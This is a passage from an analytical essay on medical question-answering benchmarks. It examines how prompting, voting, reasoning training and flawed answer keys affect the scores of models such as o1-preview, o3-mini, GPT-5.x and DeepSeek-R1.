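This result covers only part of Medprompt. The five-shot template has a question, its options and the word "Answer", with no obvious place for written reasoning, so the examples apparently gave only the correct letters. Examples of that kind had added about two points to GPT-4's score, probably in part by showing it the format. The larger gain came from examples that included reasoning GPT-4 had written itself. The drop on MedQA is good evidence that o1-preview doesn't need to see the format, but it doesn't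 show how examples with reasoning would affect the model's score.

The more detailed prompt, tailored to medical exams, had a small positive effect. It described the exam but also included an instruction to "think deeply and thoroughly", so the gain can't be attributed to the description alone. In other tests, prompting o1-preview to take its time also raised its accuracy, so the instruction to think may account for much of the gain.

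Voting was the only technique that helped on every benchmark. As in Medprompt, Nori and colleagues shuffled the answer options between runs. With the plain prompt, voting over 15 runs raised o1-preview's score by 1.1 points on MedQA, 2.0 on MedMCQA and 1.5 on the Japanese licensing exam. Using the tailored prompt for all 15 runs added a further 0.6 points on MedMCQA and 1.0 on the Japanese exam, where a point is about three questions, but nothing on MedQA.

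On MedQA, the vote cut o1-preview's error rate from 5.1% to 4.0%, a reduction of about 22%. In Medprompt, the vote had reduced GPT-4's errors by a similar 16%, though with only five runs. Evidently, a model's answers still vary enough after reasoning training for a vote to help.

### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

*A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest technique, a bare request for step-by-step reasoning, which none of the tests above isolates. It used the same September 2024 version of o1-preview. Its 37 datasets cover tasks such as answering exam questions, finding drug names in abstracts and summarizing patient reports. The model averaged 74.3% across 19 of them, 6.2 points more than GPT-4.

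Their main question-answering results come from direct prompts. They also tried CoT prompts, self-consistency and a method in which the model reflects on its own answer, to check OpenAI's claim that such prompts are unnecessary. They concluded that CoT prompting can improve o1's results in medicine even though the model's training already included chains of thought.

That contradicts OpenAI's advice, but it fits fairly well with the small gain from "Think deeply and thoroughly". A reasoning model sets the length of its own reasoning, and a request for careful steps may lengthen it. If so, the old chain-of-thought phrase still works on o1-preview, but differently than it did on GPT-4, which often answered immediately when the prompt left it out.

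The most careful test of the phrase itself uses questions that aren't medical. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton School, gave eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which are multiple-choice questions at PhD level in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt. "Think step by step" changed the average accuracy of the three reasoning models by small amounts:

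| Reasoning model | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9 points |
| o4-mini | +3.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 points |

Among the five instruction models, the gains ran from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These figures probably overstate the value of the phrase, because the comparison prompt told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". A reasoning model might think less in response, so part of the three-point gains could come from the direct prompt lowering the score it was compared against. When Meincke and colleagues left the prompt open, many instruction models wrote out some reasoning by default, so a plain prompt differs from a direct one for those models too.

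The 25 repetitions also show how many questions a model gets right every time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the step-by-step prompt cut that number by 13.1 points, or 26 questions, four times the drop in its average. The count of perfect scores is very sensitive to rare errors. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 78% chance of answering it correctly 25 times in a row ($0.99^{25}$), but at 97% the chance is only 47%. A slightly less consistent model can therefore lose many perfect scores while its average hardly changes, and a majority vote over its answers would still get most of those questions right.

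The closest medical evidence on newer reasoning models comes from GPT-5, which scored almost the same on MedQA whether or not the prompt asked it to think step by step. On MedXpertQA, where there is far more room for improvement, the request added at most 2.4 points and possibly almost nothing. The standard error of the 2.4-point gain is about 1.4 points if the tests were independent.

The 2026 experiments by Zhan and colleagues and Sadanandan and Behzadan don't bear on this question, because they used small models without reasoning training.

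### MedicalAgentsBench

The best evidence that prompting still helps reasoning models comes from Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*. They wanted to know whether outside structure, such as several copies of a model discussing a case, can add to the benefits of reasoning training or is a substitute for it. MedQA was poorly suited to testing this because o3-mini already scored 93.0% on it with a plain prompt.

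They therefore built a set of hard questions from eight existing datasets. Besides MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MedXpertQA and the medical part of MMLU, these include three new to the comparison:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question
- MedBullets, a set of long patient cases in the style of the later USMLE exams
- MedExQA, which covers five neglected fields such as audiology and physical therapy

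Ten models answered the questions with a plain prompt, and a question counted as hard if fewer than half of the models got it right. The final set has 862 questions: 100 from each of seven subsets (two of them from MedXpertQA), 89 from MedBullets and 73 from MMLU.

Four medical students checked the quality of the questions. They removed 21, including one whose answer key listed the ninth cranial nerve, instead of the fifth, as the one that controls chewing. They also rated how many steps of inference each question needed in a sample of 180, half hard and half ordinary, and the hard ones needed more. Agreement between the students was good overall but barely better than chance on MedBullets. A published sample explanation is also wrong. The question describes a man who delivers packages and has a fever, chest pain and a widened shadow near the heart. The correct option, a capsule made of D-glutamate,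 points to anthrax, but the explanation attributes that capsule to the ordinary pneumonia bacterium.

Reasoning models did much better than the others on the hard set. With a plain prompt, o3-mini averaged 28.0% over the nine subsets (the paper's text gives 27.8%), compared with 17.9% for GPT-4o. Medprompt raised GPT-4o only to 24.3%. The best method for GPT-4o was AFlow, which searches for a good sequence of prompts. It reached 29.8%, about the same as o3-mini with a plain prompt. These results agree with the earlier comparisons on easier exams.

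But o3-mini also improved. The table gives its percentage scores with a plain prompt, a CoT prompt, Medprompt, and MDAgents, a method in which several copies of the model take different roles and adapt their discussion to the difficulty of the question.

| Subset | Plain prompt | CoT prompt | Medprompt | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.9 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| PubMedQA | 16.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
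| MedMCQA | 24.1 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 29.9 |
| MedBullets | 50.3 | 49.1 | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| MMLU | 35.9 | 38.4 | 33.8 | 41.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.0 | 40.3 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| MedExQA | 18.1 | 19.7 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| MedXpertQA, reasoning | 25.1 | 28.0 | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| MedXpertQA, understanding | 14.9 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Average | 28.0 | 33.0 | 33.6 | 35.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that reasoning training and outside structure complement each other. The averages alone seem to support this, and the five-point average gain from a CoT prompt is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice. But over half of that gain comes from MMLU-Pro, where the score rises from 15.0% to 40.3%. The average gain across the other eight subsets is 2.5 points, close to the 2.9 points the same model gained on GPQA.

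### How the choice of questions lowers the plain scores

Choosing questions because models failed them can make the baseline too low if the failed attempts also serve as the baseline. o3-mini was one of the ten models used for the selection, and a question counted as hard only if fewer than five of them got it right. When exactly four of the other nine models got a question right, it was kept only if o3-mini missed it, perhaps by bad luck. o3-mini's plain score on these borderline questions is therefore always zero.

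A second run with the very same prompt would then look like an improvement. The expected gain is

$$\Delta = b \cdot r$$

where $b$ is the share of borderline questions in the hard set and $r$ is the chance that o3-mini gets one of them right on another attempt. If $b$ is 10% and $r$ is 25%, the score rises by 2.5 points, which is the whole CoT gain outside MMLU-Pro. Nobody has published the real values. But questions near the limit of four can't have been rare in every subset, since on the hard MedQA questions an average of 2.9 of the ten models answered correctly.

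This matters only if the runs that selected the questions also supplied the plain scores, and they very probably did. *MedAgentsBench* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the study, screened the questions using the same table of results that contains the plain scores. The journal version presents its plain scores as averages over three runs, but Shao and colleagues probably didn't run the test again. All nine of o3-mini's plain scores are within 0.3 points of the earlier ones, although the reported spread between runs is as large as 2.1 points. Most of them also can't be averages of three complete runs. The average of three runs on 100 questions always ends in .0, .3 or .7 when rounded to one decimal place, and o3-mini's plain score on MedQA is 52.9%.

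The scores for the added methods, by contrast, changed between the preprint and the journal version. For example, GPT-4o's CoT score on the hard MedQA questions went from 39.0% to 44.0%, as one would expect from new runs. So the study compares new attempts with prompting to old attempts without it, on questions chosen partly because the old attempts failed.

Bad luck in the first run doesn't explain everything. On PubMedQA and MedExQA, o3-mini scored below the level of guessing with the plain prompt and stayed there with every added method. Its errors on those questions are stable, whether because the model has learned something false or because the answer key is wrong. (Selecting for failure also gathers questions with wrong keys, and the students caught only some of them.)

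Luck cannot explain the jump on MMLU-Pro either. On average, only 1.8 of the ten models answered each of its hard questions correctly, so at most 45% of the questions can have been answered correctly by four models. Even if that many were, o3-mini would have to miss all of those questions on its first attempt and then get 57% of them right on its second for luck to explain the jump.

A fault in how the plain prompt's answers were formatted or read seems more likely, for three reasons:

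- The jump is not specific to strong models or to reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini went from 11.2% to 35.7% with a CoT prompt, more than twice the plain score of o3-mini, which is a far better model on nearly every other subset.
- Some MMLU-Pro scores changed enormously between the two versions of the study. GPT-4o-mini with MedAgents, another method based on discussion, scored 3.0% in the preprint, which is well below guessing, and 31.3% in the journal.
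- o1-mini scored 29.0% with one chain of thought and 17.3% with a vote over several, although voting shouldn't cost 12 points on its own.

Neither version explains these changes. If some correct answers did go unread, the selection would have made the problem worse, because it counted a question as hard whenever most models failed it with the plain prompt. Those questions would become easy again under a prompt with a different format. Some MMLU-Pro questions may also need written steps, but that should matter less for a model that reasons before it answers.

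Run-to-run variation is a smaller concern. o3-mini's average with CoT varied by about 0.9 points between runs. If a plain run varies as much, the difference between one plain run and the mean of three CoT runs has a standard error of about one point. The 2.5-point gain outside MMLU-Pro is therefore probably more than run-to-run noise, but the selection could have produced some or all of it. Rerunning the plain prompt on the same 862 questions would settle this cheaply, since the entire study cost $226.

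### Reasoning requests, examples and extra runs

Medprompt and MDAgents change several things at once. The other methods in the study help separate the effects of some of these changes, and comparisons between them are fairer because none of the added methods was used in the selection. Here each model has two average percentage scores, one for all nine subsets and one without MMLU-Pro. The plain averages and all the averages without MMLU-Pro are calculated from the published subset scores.

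| Method | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, without | o1-mini, all | o1-mini, without | o3-mini, all | o3-mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 17.9 | 17.6 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| CoT prompt | 26.2 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| CoT prompt with a vote | 25.9 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 32.3 | 31.6 |
| Medprompt | 24.3 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 33.6 | 33.1 |
| Multi-Persona | 27.9 | 26.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 33.8 |
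| MDAgents | 24.2 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 25.1 | 35.2 | 34.5 |

Without MMLU-Pro, asking the model to reason raises scores by about 7 points for GPT-4o, 2 for o1-mini and 2.5 for o3-mini. The selection inflates all three figures, so the true effect on the two reasoning models could be close to zero. The difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is more believable than the size of each gain. It also matches the Wharton results, in which most instruction models gained much more than any reasoning model.

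Adding a vote over several runs to the CoT prompt slightly lowered every model's average, whereas voting was the one reliable technique in the tests on o1-preview. The two results are consistent because o1-preview's most likely answer to a MedQA question is nearly always correct, so a vote removes occasional slips. On a set of questions chosen because most models miss them, o3-mini is right about a third of the time and its most likely answer is often wrong, so voting reinforces errors about as often as it corrects them. Shuffling may matter too, since Nori and colleagues shuffled the answer options between runs, which a standard self-consistency vote does not do.

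The value of examples is the hardest of the three to judge. Medprompt scored 1.3 points above the voted CoT prompt on o3-mini, mostly because of MedBullets and MedQA, but 1.6 points below it on GPT-4o. On o1-mini, Medprompt did no better than the plain prompt once MMLU-Pro is left out. It isn't clear that examples caused the gain on o3-mini. Shao and colleagues describe their Medprompt as several rounds of prompting followed by a vote, don't mention solved examples, and cite an unrelated paper of the same name about translating medical images. They tested plain few-shot prompts only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The o1-preview tests, with mildly negative results, therefore remain the clearest evidence on examples for a reasoning model.

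The methods that go beyond Medprompt did best. MDAgents beat the CoT prompt by 2.2 points on o3-mini, more than two and a half times the standard error from run-to-run variation. But it was the best of seven methods, so chance may explain part of its lead, and it scored about two points below the CoT prompt on both o1-mini and GPT-4o. Shao and colleagues conclude from their results that agents should be added to a reasoning model, but among the MDAgents results, only the one on o3-mini supports this.

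Multi-Persona, in which one model argues from several assigned viewpoints, produced a smaller gain on o3-mini but was more consistent across models. It beat the CoT prompt by 1.2 to 1.7 points on all three models in the table, and by 0.3 on GPT-4o-mini. These gains are small, but their consistent direction makes a real benefit plausible.

Tang and colleagues describe two cases that show how such discussion can differ from a vote. In the first, a patient in septic shock still has dangerously low blood pressure despite treatment, and a single chain of thought chooses the steroid hydrocortisone. With Multi-Persona, some of the viewpoints choose epinephrine, and comparing the arguments leads to the correct conclusion that a second drug to raise blood pressure should come before steroids. In the second case, a patient has a bone infection after a cat bite. The bite points to *Pasteurella*, a bacterium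 common in cats' mouths, but all three viewpoints assume a resistant staphylococcus and choose vancomycin, and their agreement reinforces the mistake. Self-Refine, which has the model criticize and revise its own answer, found the right antibiotic, but on average it scored 32.7% on o3-mini, no better than the CoT prompt.

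## Comparisons of similar models with more and less reasoning

The experiments on o1-preview and o3-mini measured what extra prompting adds to a model that already reasons. Measuring what the reasoning adds requires two models that have the same medical knowledge and differ only in how much they reason. No perfect pair exists, but comparing the instruction and reasoning versions of the same base model, or the same model at different reasoning effort settings, comes fairly close. In most of these comparisons, more reasoning raises medical scores modestly. The two oddest results, a 31-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and a tie between o1 pro and GPT-4o, probably have other causes.

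### Instruction and reasoning versions of one model

The largest collection of pairs comes from *Medmarks*, published in May 2026, which covers 61 models and 30 benchmarks. It tested all 61 models on the benchmarks that a program can grade, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MedXpertQA, medical calculations and questions about long patient records. The study ranks models by win rate, which reflects how often a model does better than the others, averaged over the benchmarks, so a difference of 0.02 in win rate is not a difference of two percentage points in accuracy.

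| Model | Instruction version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 0.569 | 0.589 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.532 | 0.559 | +0.027 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.456 | 0.507 | +0.051 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.476 | 0.481 | +0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.444 | 0.438 | −0.006 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.393 | 0.374 | −0.019 |

The medium-sized models in the study averaged 0.502 and the large ones 0.546, so Olmo's gain is about the same as the difference between those two size groups. When a benchmark's usual prompt didn't specify an output format, *Medmarks* added an instruction to think step by step, so the instruction models could write a chain of thought too. On those benchmarks, the difference between the two versions of a model shows what reasoning training adds to chain-of-thought prompting, rather than to immediate answers. It doesn't completely isolate the effect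 of reasoning, because the two versions usually differ in other training data as well.

Mistral's Ministral models are the exception. According to *Medmarks*, their reasoning versions did worse on almost all datasets, although the 14B reasoning version has a slightly higher overall win rate. The study lists several possible causes, including too little training and the loss of earlier knowledge, but doesn't determine which are responsible.

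Its computing records suggest another one. Ministral's reasoning versions used 51% to 69% as much processor time as the instruction versions. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B-A3B used twice as much as its instruction version, and that of Olmo 3.1 used nearly nine times as much. If processor time roughly tracks the amount of text, the Ministral reasoning models didn't generate longer reasoning on these questions, so the Ministral pairs don't really compare more reasoning with less. Processor time also depends on how efficiently each model ran, so this is only weak evidence.

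Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran on the same benchmarks with its separate thinking mode off, which was the default. Its win rate (0.626) was about the same as GPT-5.2's at medium effort (0.624). The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the value of reasoning, but it shows that a strong model could still be competitive on these benchmarks in 2026 without a separate thinking mode.

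### One model at several settings

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss 20b and gpt-oss 120b allow a cleaner test, because the user can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high while the parameters stay the same. *Medmarks* ran both at all three settings and found these win rates:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20b | 0.482 | 0.520 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.587 |

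About 70% of each model's total gain came from the step between low and medium effort. More effort helped on all but two datasets. One was PubMedQA, where the ambiguous "maybe" answers may again be the obstacle. The other was a part of Med-HALT, a test of false confidence, in which the model has to recognize that none of the offered answers is correct. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to reach a justification for a wrong option, though nobody has tested that explanation.

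o1-preview had no setting for the amount of reasoning in the tests by Nori and colleagues, so they varied it through the prompt. In the quick version, they described an emergency and told the model that a fast answer mattered more than careful analysis. In the extended version, they told it to think methodically and take as much time as it needed, and added "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." Both versions asked for only the answer, so the model reasoned in hidden tokens, which OpenAI's interface counts.

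The extended prompt produced significantly more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with them across the benchmarks. However, the quick prompt also instructed the model to put less emphasis on accuracy, which may have lowered the score regardless of reasoning length. The gpt-oss results don't have this problem, and they also show accuracy rising with more reasoning.

A longer output doesn't always contain more useful reasoning. On MedQA, o1-preview used more tokens but scored lower with a minimal prompt than with the prompt tailored to medical exams. The tailored prompt forbade explanations, so some of the extra tokens under the minimal prompt were probably explanations written after the model had reached its answer in hidden reasoning. Nori and colleagues also cite research in which meaningless filler tokens improved a model's answers. If that applies here, part of the benefit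 of a long chain of thought comes from the extra computation rather than its content.

### Why wrong answers have longer chains

Reasoning models in *Medmarks* typically generated more tokens on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. The pattern held for models of different sizes and from different developers, including both gpt-oss models. This pattern alone does not show that longer reasoning causes errors.

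But difficulty can produce the same pattern, because hard questions tend to lead to both longer chains and more errors. Suppose a model answers 800 easy questions with 500 tokens each and gets 95% right, and answers 200 hard ones with 2,000 tokens each and gets 50% right. Its wrong answers average about 1,570 tokens and its correct ones about 670. If it would have got only 40% of the hard questions right with short chains, the long chains added 20 correct answers, even though its wrong answers are on average more than twice as long as its correct ones.

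Testing whether longer reasoning causes errors requires changing its length while keeping the questions the same. Changing the effort setting does this, and higher effort raised the scores. *Medmarks* also concludes that models reason longer when a question is hard or when they don't know the answer.

Long reasoning could still spoil some answers even though the average is higher, if a model gains more questions than it loses. It also does harm when a model reaches its output limit before finishing. The study capped every output at 32,000 tokens, and Mirothinker 1.5 30B reached that limit in 13% of its evaluations. DASD 30B-A3B reached it in 8%, and its win rate of 0.408 was below the 0.453 of a model with 4 billion parameters from the same family. Most models reached the limit in 1% of evaluations or fewer.

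### GPT-5.2 and the missing letters

Results published in April 2026 seem to show what happens when reasoning is absent. In *MedPRMBench*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to act as a medical expert and output only the letter of the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 92.1% on MedQA and 79.1% on MedMCQA, while its recent predecessor GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% and 56.3%.

Wu and colleagues probably ran GPT-5.2 without reasoning. They don't report a reasoning effort setting, but the model's default is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. They also set the temperature to zero, and users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, list "none" as the setting at which GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature.

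That doesn't explain the gap, though, because GPT-5.4 probably ran without reasoning too. A user in another forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode*, reports that GPT-5.4 also accepts a temperature when the request doesn't specify an effort level.

A better explanation is that the grading program could not read many of GPT-5.2's answers. The evidence is in a second column of the same table, the macro-F1 score. For each option letter, this combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that letter) with recall (how many of the questions with that correct letter it gets right), and then averages the four letters. A missing answer lowers recall and accuracy, but it doesn't lower precision. If a share $u$ of the answers is missing, spread evenly over the letters, then accuracy $A$ and macro-F1 $F$ are related by

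$$F = \frac{2A}{2-u}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 2\left(1-\frac{A}{F}\right)$$

When every answer is readable, the two scores are about equal, as they are for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.2 they are 12 points apart. Applied to the MedQA results, the formula gives these estimates:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Estimated share missing | Estimated accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0% | 92% |
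| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.4% | 89.9% | 5% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.8% | 18% | 94% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.2% | 76.2% | 32% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7% | 72.5% | 32% | 90% |

On the answers that the program could read, GPT-5.2 was therefore only about two points behind GPT-5.4. This estimate may slightly overstate GPT-5.2's accuracy, since the missing answers could belong to harder questions. In those cases, the model could have produced explanations, refusals or nothing at all. Explanations are plausible, because *Medmarks* found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The *Medmarks* grading program accepts a letter, the text of an option, or both.

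GPT-5.4 scored 92.1%, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt, which used five chains of thought. The difference is less than two standard errors, so the two scores are best treated as equal. If GPT-5.4 really answered without reasoning, a 2026 model that immediately gave a single letter did about as well as GPT-4 did with five chains of thought.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its instruction model V3, which makes them one of the closest pairs available for comparison. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the 600 questions of China's 2021 medical licensing exam, in Chinese, through public chat pages.

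R1 scored 96% and V3 scored 93%. The 96% excludes three questions that R1 declined, replying that it specialized in math, coding and logic. If those count as errors, R1 got 573 questions right and V3 got 558, a gain of 2.5 points. The study's figures for agreement between the models imply that R1 alone was right on 29 questions and V3 alone on 14. In a paired comparison, the net gain of 15 questions is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. R1 made 36% fewer errors than V3, which makes the gain look larger.

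If reasoning mainly helps with patient cases, R1's lead over V3 should be larger on them. The lead was 8 of 294 questions (2.7 percentage points) on cases and 7 of 306 (2.3 points) on the other questions. (The study repeats V3's score on cases as its score on the other questions, but the totals imply that V3 answered 284 of the 306 correctly.) The models made too few errors to rule out a difference between the two kinds of question, but there is no sign of one in these results.

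R1 has no clear advantage on American questions either. In the letter-only test by Wu and colleagues, R1 scored 89.8% on MedQA and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 89.6%, a difference of three questions. On MedMCQA, R1 scored half a point lower than V3.1. V3.1 came out after R1, so its newer training may have made up for a lack of reasoning.

Larger gains from reasoning, such as the 10.5 points between GPT-4o and o1-preview on MedQA, come from tests in which the instruction model had more room to improve and had to answer immediately. On the Chinese exam, V3 missed only 7% of the questions, and it may have written out some reasoning before answering because it was used in a chat window. The size of a reported gain depends heavily on these two conditions, so a comparison between Chinese and American exams would have to match both to show whether question style also affects the gain.

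On the Chinese exam, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 pro and o3-mini scored 75.0% and 75.8%, about the same as its instruction model GPT-4o, which scored 75.3%. o1 pro and GPT-4o missed 118 of the same questions. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 37.

Missing knowledge, for example of Chinese treatment standards or drug regulations, would produce this result. Language is part of the problem, since GPT-4o's score rose to 83.5% when Wang and colleagues translated the questions into English.

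The scores are suspiciously low, however. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4o scored 84.9% on the Chinese licensing exam, and o1-preview had scored about 96% on Japan's licensing exam in a single run. The way the team used the chat pages may have lowered all three OpenAI models' scores, so the tie is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

### Training a small model to reason

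HuatuoGPT-o1, which Chen, Cai and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an example of how researchers train a medical model to reason. The training has three stages:

1. **Problems with checkable answers.** The researchers took difficult multiple-choice exam questions and rewrote them as open questions with one short correct answer. In the case of the man with painful urination, the question would become which organism is the most likely cause. A stronger model, GPT-4o, acts as the verifier and judges whether an answer means the same as the reference.
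2. **Supervised examples.** GPT-4o writes a chain of thought and an answer. If the verifier rejects the answer, GPT-4o continues by going back a step, trying another approach, or checking and correcting its work. When it reaches the right answer, it rewrites the whole search, including the wrong turns, as one continuous chain. The smaller model then learns to imitate these chains.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The smaller model attempts new problems, and the verifier's judgment supplies the reward.

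Removing the options in the first stage makes it much harder to earn a reward by guessing. The second stage matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows sometimes. In the ablation, Chen and colleagues also trained the model on short chains and on direct answers. Reinforcement learning helped most when the model had first learned long, self-correcting chains.

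Wu and colleagues instructed both the 8-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, to answer with only a letter. On MedQA, HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 70.8% and Llama 69.5%, a difference well within chance. On MedMCQA, HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 54.4% and Llama 58.7%, a difference of about four standard errors. This is a poor test of the training, because the instruction may suppress the reasoning that HuatuoGPT-o1 had learned. Wu and colleagues warn in a later version of the study that the prompt puts models with an explanatory style at a disadvantage.

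Three other models with 8 billion parameters show how much the format can matter. Besides the letter-only test, Wu and colleagues had each of them write 64 chains of thought per question. The scores are for MedQA:

| Model | Letter only | One chain (average of 64) | Vote over 64 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.2% | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 61.2% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| Meerkat-8B | 39.7% | 67.9% | 75.7% |

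On MedQA, the medical instruction models UltraMedical and Meerkat gained 14 and 28 points from a single chain of thought, far more than older instruction models had. Some of this gain probably arose because an unfamiliar format lowered their scores without a chain. Meerkat scored about the same on MedMCQA with and without a chain (58.4% and 58.3%), whereas a real inability to answer directly would probably have lowered its score on both exams. UltraMedical also gained 7 points on MedMCQA, so the chain itself may have helped that model.

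Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, which is on by default. Wu and colleagues turned it off for the 64 chains, but they allowed up to 2,048 tokens in the letter-only test so that such models could think first. If Qwen did think there, a single run with trained reasoning scored three points higher than one ordinary chain of thought and about as high as a vote over 64. On MedMCQA, its lead over a single chain was 1.2 points. The prompts and sampling settings also differed, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that reasoning training can raise scores about as much as voting does, with far fewer runs per question.

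Wu and colleagues also trained a model to mark each step of a reasoning chain as right or wrong. They trained it on correct chains and on copies with deliberate errors, such as a skipped allergy check. When trained without the faulty copies, it marked every step as right. Using its marks to help decide the vote over 64 chains raised MedQA scores by another 0.3 to 0.9 points. The gain is small partly because neither the marks nor the vote can produce a correct answer that none of the chains reached.

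### How far thinking can replace knowledge

The two gpt-oss models provide some of the best evidence on whether knowledge limits reasoning. The 20b model had a win rate of 0.536 at high reasoning effort, still below the 120b model's 0.552 at low effort. According to *Medmarks*, the smaller model uses about 4 billion parameters per token and the larger one about 5 billion, so they do similar amounts of computation per token. They differ mainly in their total number of parameters, and therefore in how much knowledge they can store. Longer reasoning did not make up for that difference, at least within the settings that OpenAI provides.

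Medical training raised win rates about as much as reasoning training did. Google's medical training of Gemma 3, which produced MedGemma, raised the win rate from 0.461 to 0.502 for the 27B model and from 0.321 to 0.378 for the 4B model. Reasoning training raised the win rates of the Qwen and Olmo models by 0.020 to 0.051. The two kinds of training can overlap, since medical training may include worked solutions that teach a model to reason. Baichuan-M2, which received both kinds, had a win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for the instruction model it came from.

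Still, a small model that reasons can beat a much larger one that doesn't. Qwen3 4B Thinking had a higher win rate (0.489) than Gemma 3 27B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. Reasoning makes up less for small size on MedXpertQA's specialist questions, where the smallest models in *Medmarks* averaged about 15%, not far above guessing, and the large ones averaged about 29%.

Size doesn't determine how much a small model can know. The 8-billion-parameter models stayed below 80% on MedQA even with 64 chains and a judge, but the newer Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% in its reasoning mode. Because the models are almost the same size, a difference that large must come mostly from how their developers trained them. These tests can't separate Qwen 3.5's medical knowledge from its skill in using it.

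## Checks on what the benchmark scores measure

A reasoning model may score higher than a prompted model on a medical exam because it reasons better about medicine. The difference could also come from errors in the answer key, questions a model remembers from its training data, or habits that work only with multiple choice. Faulty questions make differences of a point or less near the top of MedQA almost meaningless, and nobody can fully rule out memorized questions. But neither problem seems large enough to explain the reasoning models' lead, and the lead grew when researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers".

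### Faulty questions and the ceiling on MedQA

Some MedQA questions have no good answer. One example from Shao and colleagues, about a 60-year-old man with a rare dermatitis that corticosteroids haven't helped, depends on a figure that the text version leaves out.

For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a Google team had at least three US physicians answer each question in the MedQA test set, judge the official answer and note any missing information. The team then drew many random committees of three physicians and counted a fault when all three members agreed on it. On average, 3.8% of the 1,273 questions (about 48) lacked information such as a figure or a lab result, 2.9% (about 37) probably had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% (about 9) had more than one correct answer.

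A model with perfect medical knowledge would lose every question with a wrong key and perhaps half of the ambiguous ones. If it gets a share $g$ of the incomplete questions right, its expected score is

$$C = 1 - 0.029 - \frac{0.007}{2} - 0.038\,(1-g)$$

If the missing material never matters ($g = 1$), the ceiling is 96.8%. If it always forces a blind guess among four options ($g = 0.25$), the ceiling is 93.9%. o1-preview's single-run score (94.9%) and GPT-5's score (96.0%) both fall inside this range, which would explain why MedQA scores hardly moved for two years.

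However, the ceiling is less firm than this calculation suggests. Med-Gemini, the medical model that the Google team was testing, scored 91.1% on the full set and 91.8% after the team removed the faulty questions. These scores imply that it matched the key on about 81% of the removed questions. If it had never matched a wrong key, it could have matched at most about 57%. Med-Gemini therefore gave the supposedly wrong answer on at least half of the questions whose keys were judged wrong. Either the physicians rejected some defensible keys, or the model had learned the key's errors from similar questions in training.

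A model that answered every sound question correctly and matched Med-Gemini on the faulty ones would score almost 99%. The scores of 98% and 99% reported for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Jev 1.14 in the fall of 2026 are therefore possible but a little odd. A score of 99% leaves about 13 errors, so Jev 1.14 must have agreed with the answer key on at least roughly two thirds of the 37 questions where the physicians thought the key was wrong. This would happen if the model had been trained on the test questions, or if the physicians had been too strict in judging the key.

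Questions that strong models miss are more likely to have doubtful answer keys. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians rechecked 319 MedQA questions, selected so that a version of GPT-4 matched the key on only 20%. One group of clinicians agreed with GPT-4 on 54%, so they chose its answer over the key's on at least a third of the questions. Not all of these disagreements are errors in the key, because the questions are hard and the clinicians trained in British practice, which sometimes differs from American practice.

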